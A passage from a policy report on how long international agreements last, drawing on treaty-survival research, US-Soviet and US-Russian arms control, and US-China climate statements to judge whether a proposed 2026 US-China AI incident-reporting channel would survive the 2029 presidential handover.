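The most detailed reply, Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), objected that Nyarko had left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Koremenos argued that an agreement that ends on schedule has not failed. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each one as short-lived, although the cooperation continued throughout.

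Koremenos tested her argument on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to cover subjects where the gains could shift unpredictably and to have a fixed term. In her view, a fixed term can make a promise more reliable because governments will keep terms for a few years that they would not accept forever. Coffee exporters and importers agreed on fixed-term quotas in 1962, then renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983 as African production grew. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, but the arrangement continued.

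She also pointed out that an agreement can last because it requires little. Many human rights treaties the United States has joined have no end date and require hardly any change in its behaviour. A treaty version of the Lima pledge would have the same weakness. It might stay on the State Department's list for decades while AI's role in missile warning grew.

Two other replies appear in the publisher's *Bespoke Collection*. One questions whether an agreement's age is a good measure of its strength. The other, by a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argues that Congress's treatment of a deal depends largely on politics, including which politicians see it as their own and how it could hurt them in an election.

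Nyarko's results apply poorly to the AI understandings for two further reasons. He studied only binding agreements, so his data exclude understandings like those reached at Woodside and Lima. He also measured whether an agreement was legally in force, not whether anyone used it. The US–China maritime agreement remained in force while Beijing refused to hold its meetings, and a hotline agreement would count as surviving even if nobody answered the calls.

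### Choosing the form to fit the deal

Even if treaties outlast other agreements, their legal form may not be the cause. Governments may choose treaties for deals they already have lasting reasons to keep. Treaties would then survive longer even if Senate approval made no difference, which would be a selection effect.

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap in survival between treaties and other agreements could be even if legal form had no effect. Suppose that in 50 of 100 agreements, both governments have strong reasons to continue, and the chance of abandonment is 5% a year. For the other 50, it is 30% a year. Assume that legal form affects neither figure, but that governments put most of the first group into treaties.

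| | Treaties | Weaker forms |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with strong reasons to continue | 40 | 10 |
| Deals without them | 10 | 40 |
| Expected to survive four years | 35 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Treaties appear to last about twice as well as executive agreements, but legal form may not be the cause. Governments may choose treaties for the deals they most want to last. Nyarko's controls for subject, partner and president remove some of this bias, but they cannot account for how much each government wanted a particular deal to last. Koremenos suggests a related explanation, that negotiators choose executive agreements for problems that are likely to change.

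Better evidence would come from comparing agreements with nearly the same content but different legal forms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, exchanges safety information with foreign regulators under agreements that are sometimes binding and sometimes not, and Bradley and colleagues found little difference in their content. Their study counts and classifies agreements and was not designed to measure survival, but a researcher could follow such pairs to see which last longer.

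Political agreements between Washington and Beijing can last without being legally binding, as the Shanghai Communiqué has for more than fifty years. But the Communiqué has two advantages that the AI understandings lack, a shared text and a link to Taiwan.

### New leaders and broken promises

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, the political scientists Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) asked whether frequent changes of leader make democracies unreliable partners. They collected data on leaders who drew support from different domestic groups than their predecessors, and examined whether these changes affected decisions to maintain military alliances. This is a better test than counting every change of leader, because a successor with the same supporters usually has the same reasons to keep a deal.

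Two of the three, Leeds and Mattes, returned to the subject in a later book, *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022). They argue that leaders with new supporters may pursue new foreign policies, but that in democracies the rules for choosing leaders and making policy limit the change. They conclude that democracies tend to have steadier foreign policies.

The argument is encouraging about Washington's promises in general, but less so about its readouts. Alliances are usually formal commitments that legislatures have approved and armies have planned around, so a president who wants to abandon one has to deal with Congress and the Pentagon. The AI talks begun under Biden went through none of those procedures, so the rules that slow a new president down did not apply. The argument also suggests that a successor to Xi with a different base of support could change policy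 faster than an American president could, though a successor from Xi's own circle would have less reason to.

A lapse at a handover may do little damage, and a model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* helps explain why. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* examines what happens if governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated until that leader leaves office. The next leader then starts with a clean record. By this logic, a president who neglects a predecessor's understanding has broken no promise of his own, and Beijing could go on dealing with him, as it did with Trump after the Geneva talks lapsed.

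### A worked estimate for 2030

How likely is it that a commitment made in 2026, such as the SI Dialogue or the incident channel, will still be in use at the end of 2030? Nobody has the data for a real forecast, but a calculation shows which assumptions matter. Assume that:

- the commitment is in use at the end of 2026;
- Xi remains in office, and the only change of leader is in Washington in January 2029;
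- in an ordinary year there is a 10% chance that the governments abandon it;
- in the handover year the chance is 50%, because a new team must decide to continue something it did not create;
- a commitment that has been abandoned does not return.

To find the chance of survival, multiply together the chances of getting through each year.

| Year | Chance of abandonment | Chance still in use at year's end |
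|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2028 | 10% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| 2029 | 50% | 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.405 |
| 2030 | 10% | 0.405 × 0.90 = 0.36 |

If a commitment has a 10% risk of ending in each of three ordinary years and a 50% risk at the 2029 handover, it has a 36% chance of lasting. Halving the ordinary risk to 5% a year raises this to 43%, while halving the handover risk to 25% raises it to 55%. On these assumptions, preparing for the month of the handover improves the commitment's chances more than making the other three years safer.

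The 50% is a guess, because AI talks have faced only one change of president, and they lapsed. The assumption that abandoned commitments stay abandoned is also too strict, since talks on AI came back in 2026. A 20% chance that the governments would revive in 2030 a commitment they had dropped by the end of 2029 would raise the total from 36% to 48%. The calculation also treats the years as independent, but a channel that staff had used successfully for two years would probably be safer in the third.

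Legal form matters mainly in the handover year. Unless the new president acts, a readout lapses but a binding agreement with no end date continues, and a busy administration may never act.

### What is open for AI

A treaty on AI is out of reach because it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats are well short of that even after their gains in November 2026, so a treaty with China would need many Republican votes. Presidents had already largely stopped sending treaties to the Senate. Bill Clinton's administration sent about 23 a year and Obama's about five, while Trump's first administration sent five in total in its first three and a half years. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

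An executive agreement is more realistic, at least for the incident channel. Congress might not have to vote, because arranging how two governments contact each other is close to the president's own diplomatic powers. Washington and Moscow created their hotline by executive agreement. The text could be very short, naming an office on each side and requiring each to receive and acknowledge messages. Neither government has said it wants such an agreement.

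Even a short agreement takes more work if it is binding. An American agency normally needs the State Department's permission to start negotiating and again to conclude the agreement, and must then hand over the text so that it can be reported to Congress. Non-binding deals move faster. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that his agency emails the State Department, which replies that the text is fine or that "shall" should become "intend to". That speed suits AI. The model that alarmed both governments appeared in spring 2026, and by September they had announced a dialogue and a channel.

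The Pentagon combines binding and non-binding agreements in a way that could work for AI. It signs a binding framework agreement covering matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding annexes for particular projects. In an AI agreement, the binding part could establish a channel for reporting incidents, and an annex could list the kinds to report. Technical staff could revise the list as AI agents changed, without reopening the agreement. A new president could neglect the annex but would have to give notice to end the channel.

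Congress could do things by statute that no agreement with Beijing can, such as requiring companies to report incidents, defining what counts as one, naming the office that runs the US side of an agreement and paying for its staff. Congress has written a non-binding deal into law before. The Clean Diamond Trade Act implemented the Kimberley Process, which governments set up to keep diamonds that finance wars out of trade. By contrast, Obama carried out the Iran deal by waiving sanctions under a power Congress had already given him, so Trump could stop the waivers in 2018 without asking Congress.

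Congress can also try to restrict a president's power to leave an agreement. A law of December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Forcing a president to talk to another government would be harder. The Supreme Court has recognised the president's "unique role in communicating with foreign governments", so a law ordering him to warn Beijing about every escaped agent might be struck down if challenged, and no American statute can make Beijing reply. Congress's existing statement on nuclear safeguards, in the 2024 defence act, contains no such requirement.

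Laws also become outdated when their subject changes quickly. A definition of an AI incident written in 2027 might miss the incidents that matter in 2030, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. Koremenos's argument for fixed terms applies here, because neither government knows who will gain from sharing incident reports in five years.

The US–China science and technology agreement shows both the benefit and the risk of a fixed term. Carter and Deng signed it in 1979, and administrations of both American parties have renewed it, including Trump's in 2018. In 2023 and 2024, when Washington had doubts about it, officials extended it six months at a time. In December 2024 the Biden administration signed a five-year renewal that covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The agreement will expire in August 2029, seven months after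 the next president takes office, unless the two governments renew it.

An AI agreement could avoid that date. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would come up for renewal in 2032, after the next administration had worked with it for three years. But 2032 is also a US election year, and Xi may retire that year.

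## Which US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control agreements outlived the presidents who made them

Washington and Beijing have made too few agreements on dangerous technology to show which kinds last, but Washington and Moscow have been making them since 1963, in forms ranging from ratified treaties to a pair of matching announcements. In the table, an agreement outlived a president if he left office after it was signed and, when he left, it was in force or both sides were largely keeping to it. Trump's departure in 2021 counts, although he returned to office in 2025.

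| Agreement | Date | Legal form | US presidents outlived | How it ended | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | Executive agreement | 12 | Still in place | Nobody |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | May 1972 | Executive agreement | 10 | Still in force | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Treaty | 6 | Withdrawal, June 2002 | United States, under George W. Bush |
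| SALT II | June 1979 | Treaty, signed but never ratified | 1 | End of US observance, 1986 | United States, under Reagan |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | Executive agreement | 7 | Still working | Nobody |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Treaty | 5 | Withdrawal, August 2019 | United States, under Trump |
| Launch notification agreement | May 1988 | Executive agreement | 7 | Still working | Nobody |
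| Unilateral reductions | September–October 1991 | Parallel announcements | 6 | Eroded, never formally ended | Nobody |
| Open Skies Treaty | March 1992 | Treaty with European states and Canada | 4 | Withdrawals, November 2020 and December 2021 | United States, under Trump, then Russia |
| New START | April 2010 | Treaty | 3 | Suspension in 2023, expiry in February 2026 | Russia suspended it; its term then ran out |

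The hotline is a text link between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The Incidents at Sea agreement sets rules for warships and aircraft that meet on the open sea. Open Skies let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The 1991 reductions began when George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges, and neither man signed an agreement.

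All ten agreements outlived the president who made them, and unlike the AI talks, none lapsed at the first handover. Together they went through 61 changes of president. A new president announced a withdrawal in his first year only once, when George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty. If AI commitments were like these agreements, a 50% chance of losing one at the 2029 handover would be far too high an estimate. But these are the agreements people remember, and a list that included every minor arrangement would show a lower survival rate.

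### The ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a country without one would not dare to strike first. Each could defend two small areas, and after 1974 only one. The Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose a missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to *FACTBOX*, a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS.

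The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted Washington little at first. Congress thought the missile defense site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, was expensive and of doubtful use, and the Army shut it down in 1976. The treaty came under strain in 1983, when Reagan proposed a missile shield based partly in space. Two years later his officials argued that the treaty allowed much more testing than earlier administrations had believed. Moscow, meanwhile, was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Reagan's government called the radar a violation but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

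In December 2001, George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His administration cited the danger from North Korea and Iran. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask it to approve the withdrawal. Members of the House sued him, and a federal court dismissed the case. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could do little. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Putin signed a new arms treaty with Bush. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force.

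### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles carrying several warheads or bombers carrying cruise missiles. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote.

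Ronald Reagan campaigned against the SALT II treaty as "fatally flawed", but in 1982 he said the United States would do nothing to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not put the country over a treaty limit. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it. In May 1986 Reagan accused Moscow of violations and announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. That November the Air Force put another bomber into service, which took the United States past the treaty's limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers armed with cruise missiles.

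Reagan disliked SALT II and had no legal duty to ratify it, but he kept to it for more than five years for practical reasons. Without its limits, the Soviet Union's larger missiles could have carried many more warheads, and American allies wanted him to show restraint. SALT II is the nearest arms control precedent for an understanding without full legal force, but it had a long text with agreed definitions and numbers. When Reagan promised not to undercut it, both governments could therefore tell which submarine had to be retired.

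### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country inspected the other's sites until 2001.

In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaching the treaty with its missile defence launchers. Obama kept the United States in the treaty for the rest of his presidency. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw and gave formal notice the following February. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

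Obama's finding gave Trump a legal reason to withdraw, but Trump also had a strategic reason. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges, as American officials often complained. The two motives are hard to separate. The Krasnoyarsk radar case suggests that a violation alone need not end an agreement, at least when the violator corrects it and the other side still wants the limits. In 2019 Russia would not admit the breach, and Washington had less use for the limits than in 1987.

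Putin then said Russia would not be the first to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had none. That promise lasted until August 2025, when Russia said it no longer felt bound by it.

### New START, extended and suspended

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It ran for ten years from 5 February 2011, and the two governments could extend it once, for up to five more years.

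New START was due to expire 16 days after the 2021 US inauguration. Trump had held few serious talks with Russia about extending it in his first three years. Late in 2020 he offered a short extension if Russia accepted new checks and a freeze on warheads, but Moscow refused, according to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group that tracks nuclear forces. Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension within two weeks of taking office. He could move that fast because the Senate had approved the option to extend along with the treaty.

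Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia stopped sending data but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Later State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above those limits, though one, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in parts of 2024.

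In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for another year. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that he wanted a new, modernised one. American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The two governments did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021.

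### Since February 2026

Neither side appears to have announced exceeding the old limits. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to them as long as the United States did, and that he believed Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. This resembles Russia's conditional promise on INF missiles, which lasted six years. But no inspections take place, and both countries could add hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles and bombers.

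The United States has kept that option open. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2025 law provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, with work allowed from March 2026. On 3 March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two warhead carriers, whereas each deployed Minuteman has a single warhead. The Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier and was not responding to world events, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026).

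Talks on a successor have not begun. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said in April that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Davenport reports that diplomats could not confirm that any written proposal existed. In June Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were "certain signals" from Washington but no dialogue, and that American policy towards Russia had to change first, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Peskov complained in September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

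The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks among the three powers. The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and China, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). He also said that nobody could discuss nuclear risks apart from everything else that affects strategic stability.

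The 1988 launch notification agreement continued to work through all of this. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Ryabkov was asked in March whether Washington had announced its Minuteman test, he said the agreement "is working", according to *Moscow admits* (2026) by the Serbian broadcaster B92. In May the Kremlin said it had told the United States in advance about a test of its new Sarmat missile, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar, a military news site.

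### The centers behind the notices

Those notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in Russia's defence ministry. The idea came from a Senate working group that in 1983 proposed offices where the two sides could discuss nuclear doctrine and manage crises together. The governments agreed only to a secure link for messages that other agreements required. The Soviet delegation had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023). Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has an interest in the system's reputation.

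The American center's narrow job was easy to extend, and it now handles messages under 13 agreements with more than 50 countries, on conventional, chemical and cyber matters as well as nuclear ones. Staff test the Russian line every two hours, day and night. According to TIME, a handful of officers work in a windowless room on the department's fifth floor, with two back-up sites and connections by satellite and undersea cable.

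On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link, the deputy secretary of state used the center to tell Moscow that the American alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in 1995. Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the ministry didn't pass the notice on to the crews who watched for missiles, and Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on alert.

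The American center's link stayed open but carried far fewer messages as the agreements it served ended or were suspended. According to the paper's figures, the center exchanged 1,004 messages under Open Skies in 2019 and none in 2021, after the United States had left the treaty. It exchanged 2,073 under New START in 2022. Officials told TIME that after New START's suspension, notices from Russia would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The United States kept sending its own New START notices until June 2023, although Russia had stopped sending them in return.

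### Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence

Reagan said "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in a 1982 radio address and again in his 1984 State of the Union address. In Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev announced that the two sides "have agreed" on it. Ozimek, who reported on the Shenzhen summit, quotes the 1985 statement.

The sentence was then included in the opening clauses of the 1987 agreement on the centers and the 1988 agreement on launches. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, has a version of it. Presidents seem to have stopped using it together soon afterwards. No known joint statement by Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama with a Russian president repeats it. Russian officials said they proposed reaffirming it in 2018 without success.

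In Geneva in June 2021, Biden and Putin revived Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and Putin and Xi repeated it the same month. In January 2022 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China and the United States, issued it jointly. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on a special regime of duty. The White House's account of Biden's meeting with Xi in Bali that November included a close variant. Trump joined Xi and Putin in restating the statement at Shenzhen in 2026.

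The sentence therefore survived a gap of about thirty years between leaders' joint statements, much longer than the two years the Lima pledge has so far gone unrepeated. Leaders who wanted to show restraint could repeat familiar words that committed them to no particular action, which helped in 2021 and 2026. But the sentence did not stop Putin from making nuclear threats weeks after he had endorsed it.

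It also never quite disappeared during the gap, because it was still in two agreements that officials used every week, whether or not a president mentioned it. The Lima pledge is not in any agreement of this kind, but the US and Chinese governments could write it into the opening of any text that sets up the incident channel.

### Testing five explanations

The next table sets out the same ten agreements by the features that might explain why some lasted.

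| Agreement | Senate approval | Inspections or flights | Regular use | Limits weapons | Survives in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | No | No | Tests | No | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | No | Little | Yes | No |
| SALT II | No | No | Little | Yes | No |
| Risk reduction centers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Until 2001 | Little after 2001 | Yes | No |
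| Launch notification | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1991 reductions | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Open Skies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not for the United States or Russia |
| New START | Yes | Until 2020 | Until 2023 | Yes | No |

All four treaties that the Senate approved have ended for both countries, while all the executive agreements survive. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that neither the hotline nor the centers arose from a formal treaty. This record does not show that treaties are weak, because governments used them for the hardest bargains, those that limited weapons, and used executive agreements to arrange contact. The same selection effect complicates Nyarko's statistics, but in the opposite direction. Treaty form did help in a smaller way in 2021, when New START's extension clause kept it in force.

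Verification is no better a guide to which agreements last. New START and the INF Treaty had the most intrusive inspections of the ten, and both have ended. Inspections can shorten an agreement's life by exposing cheating, although in the INF case American intelligence found the suspect missile years after inspections had stopped. Verification does keep doubt from building up. Nobody checks the 1991 reductions, and the State Department has accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, which would reverse part of Bush's reductions.

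Daily use by a military service is a more promising explanation for why some agreements last, though only a partial one. The Incidents at Sea agreement is the best example. The two navies negotiated it, it protects sailors on both sides by banning dangerous practices such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and naval officers have met to review incidents without their presidents. It lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union. But Trump left Open Skies even though it had dedicated aircraft and crews, regular flights and about a thousand messages a year through the American center. Putin suspended New START when it was the center's busiest bilateral agreement. Regular use gives an agreement defenders inside the government, but they may lose the argument if a president wants out.

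Technicians can keep a hotline working for years even if the leaders it was built for don't use it. In November 2024, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the secure line between the US and Russian presidents was not in use at the time.

How little an agreement required each side to give up explains more of the table than any other factor. None of the four agreements that fully survive requires anyone to give up a weapon. The 1991 reductions did remove thousands, but mostly weapons that generals no longer wanted once the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Open Skies is the exception, because it required little of either side and still ended. Trump's officials said Russia was restricting flights over parts of its territory and using its own flights to study American infrastructure, so they thought Moscow gained more than Washington did.

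A limit also becomes more or less burdensome as the balance of power changes. In 1976 the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from building missile defences that it did not want. By 2001 Bush wanted them, and Russia was too weak to penalise the United States for building them. The INF Treaty became a greater burden as China built missiles that the treaty barred the United States from matching on land. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, said after New START expired that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). By contrast, the burden of giving notice of a missile test stays about the same whichever country is ahead.

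This explanation also has a weakness, because the balance is always shifting and a shift is easy to find after an agreement has ended. SALT II lasted under Reagan even though he believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, which would have been a good reason to end it at once. The balance helps explain why limits eventually end but is of little use for predicting the year.

### Where China and AI differ

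The record suggests that the incident channel is more likely to last than any limit on AI would be. But Washington and Moscow made their agreements under conditions that Washington and Beijing do not share.

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces and had accepted that neither could disarm the other. Beijing refuses to discuss limits because China's arsenal is far smaller than the American one. The gap between the United States and China is narrower in AI, and both governments have a reason to avoid any commitment that would freeze it.

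Missiles are also much easier to count than AI systems. Satellites could see silos, submarines in port and the Krasnoyarsk radar, and American and Russian sensors detect launches whether or not they are announced, so a false or missing launch notice would soon be discovered. An AI agent's escape from a test may leave evidence that only the company involved can read, and a copy of a model can be anywhere. Armed forces own the missiles, so a government that promises notice of launches is promising what its own officers will do, whereas most of the AI incidents that matter to the new channel would begin inside private companies.

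The centers had steady traffic from the start, with 1,800 messages in their first year under two agreements. The proposed AI channel would be used only when there was an accident. The closest category in Gottemoeller and Zhukov's figures is cyber, which covers notices between the United States and Russia and among European states. The American center counted 26 cyber messages between 2017 and 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START. Officers who handle about four messages a year will not get much practice. Besides test messages, they would need a routine subject to report on, such as planned tests of agents that might touch the other country's networks.

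Gottemoeller and Zhukov say American and Russian notices are in effect authorised in advance, so duty officers can send them without asking their superiors each time, whereas the Chinese government is "not at all accustomed" to routine messages without constant supervision from above. China does notify Russia of missile launches under a bilateral agreement, so it can work this way with a partner it trusts. But it has long stayed outside the Hague Code of Conduct, whose 145 members give advance notice of missile and space launches. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026) complained in August that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice of giving notice.

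For much of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tried to keep arms control separate from their other disputes, though they did not always succeed, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan showed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that complete separation is probably no longer possible, given Russia's demands over Ukraine and China's over Taiwan. The US–China AI dialogue takes place among trade negotiations and has never had that separation. Moscow and Washington have so far not tied launch notices to their other disputes, perhaps because neither would gain leverage by leaving the other to guess about a missile in flight. Beijing might see AI warnings the same way if the danger were as immediate and as easy to recognise.

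## US–China climate statements under Obama, Trump and Biden

Climate diplomacy is a closer precedent for the AI understandings than arms control with Moscow, because the same two governments made the promises, mostly in non-binding joint statements. The White House has since changed parties three times. Cooperation stopped under Trump in 2017, resumed under Biden in 2021 and stopped again in 2025. Beijing also suspended it for three months in 2022, without a change of leader in either country.

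### From Beijing to Paris, 2014–2016

Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' post-2020 climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States aimed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China, which had never before given a date for its emissions to peak, intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and aimed to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither country's target depended on the other meeting its own. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called the deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014).

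Two existing bodies did most of the joint work. The Climate Change Working Group, set up in 2013, ran projects on vehicles, smart grids, industrial boilers and other subjects. The Clean Energy Research Center, founded in 2009, brought together research teams from both countries to work on clean vehicles, efficient buildings and coal technology.

The promises became more specific during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. In the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), Obama relied on his Clean Power Plan, a regulation meant to cut power stations' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. He also reaffirmed a $3 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. Xi promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 60–65% from the 2005 level by 2030, start a national emissions trading system in 2017, and put ¥20 billion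 into a separate Chinese fund. Both presidents supported a declaration by 24 provinces, states, cities and counties from the two countries.

That December nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target and reports on it. The following March, in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2016), Obama and Xi promised to sign the agreement on 22 April and join within the year, and called their climate work "an enduring legacy". Both countries formally joined in Hangzhou on 3 September (Keohane, 2016, *U.S. and China joining Paris Agreement demonstrates global momentum*). The agreement could take effect only once its members accounted for 55% of world emissions, and the two countries together accounted for about 38%. It came into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Trump. Wang and Woodroofe (2021),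 in *ASPI Note*, credit the Obama-era statements with helping to secure the agreement and bring it into force.

### What outlasted Trump's first withdrawal

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for them, and withdrawal took another year. His administration filed notice in November 2019, and the United States left a year later, the day after the presidential election that Biden won, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Because Obama and Xi had hurried the agreement into force, the three-year wait had begun before Trump took office.

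The bilateral arrangements had no such protection. The Climate Change Working Group stopped meeting without an announcement. Trump's officials repealed the Clean Power Plan, and he stopped payments to the Green Climate Fund after Obama had delivered $1 billion of the $3 billion pledged. The Clean Energy Research Center lasted longer because its second phase ran until 2020 and researchers could continue work already under way. Neither government appears to have renewed it.

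California kept up some contact with China. Governor Jerry Brown met Xi in Beijing five days after Trump's announcement and signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. In 2019, after leaving office, Brown launched a climate institute at the University of California, Berkeley, with Xie Zhenhua. Xie had led China's negotiators in the Obama years and then ran a similar institute at Tsinghua University. A state can share technical experience and introduce companies to each other, but it cannot set a national target or represent the United States at the UN talks.

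The most durable result concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate strongly. Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work on phasing them down. In October 2016 governments agreed on a global schedule in the Kigali Amendment to an existing ozone treaty. In December 2020 Trump signed a law, wanted by American manufacturers of substitutes, to cut American HFCs by 85%. China accepted the amendment in 2021, and the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. Trump's second administration has proposed loosening some of the rules, but only Congress can repeal the law. By then the two presidents' understanding had become a treaty obligation and a statute, and an industry profited from both.

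### Glasgow, Taiwan and Sunnylands

Biden moved to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Xie returned as China's climate envoy opposite John Kerry, who had worked on the 2014 announcement as Obama's secretary of state. They met in Shanghai in April and issued a joint statement, which Hou (2021) reproduced in *Full text of China-US joint statement on climate crisis*.

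In November, at the UN talks in Glasgow, the two countries agreed on the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). It provided for a new working group that would "meet regularly". TRT World's *China-US climate deal boosts Glasgow talks* reported that the group would first meet in the first half of 2022, but the declaration gives that date for a separate meeting on methane. The think tank E3G noted that there was no new commitment on coal, and a commentary published by Dialogue Earth argued that the declaration "merely reflects the two sides' current climate policies". Fortune reported that Kerry told reporters cooperation was "not a discretionary thing".

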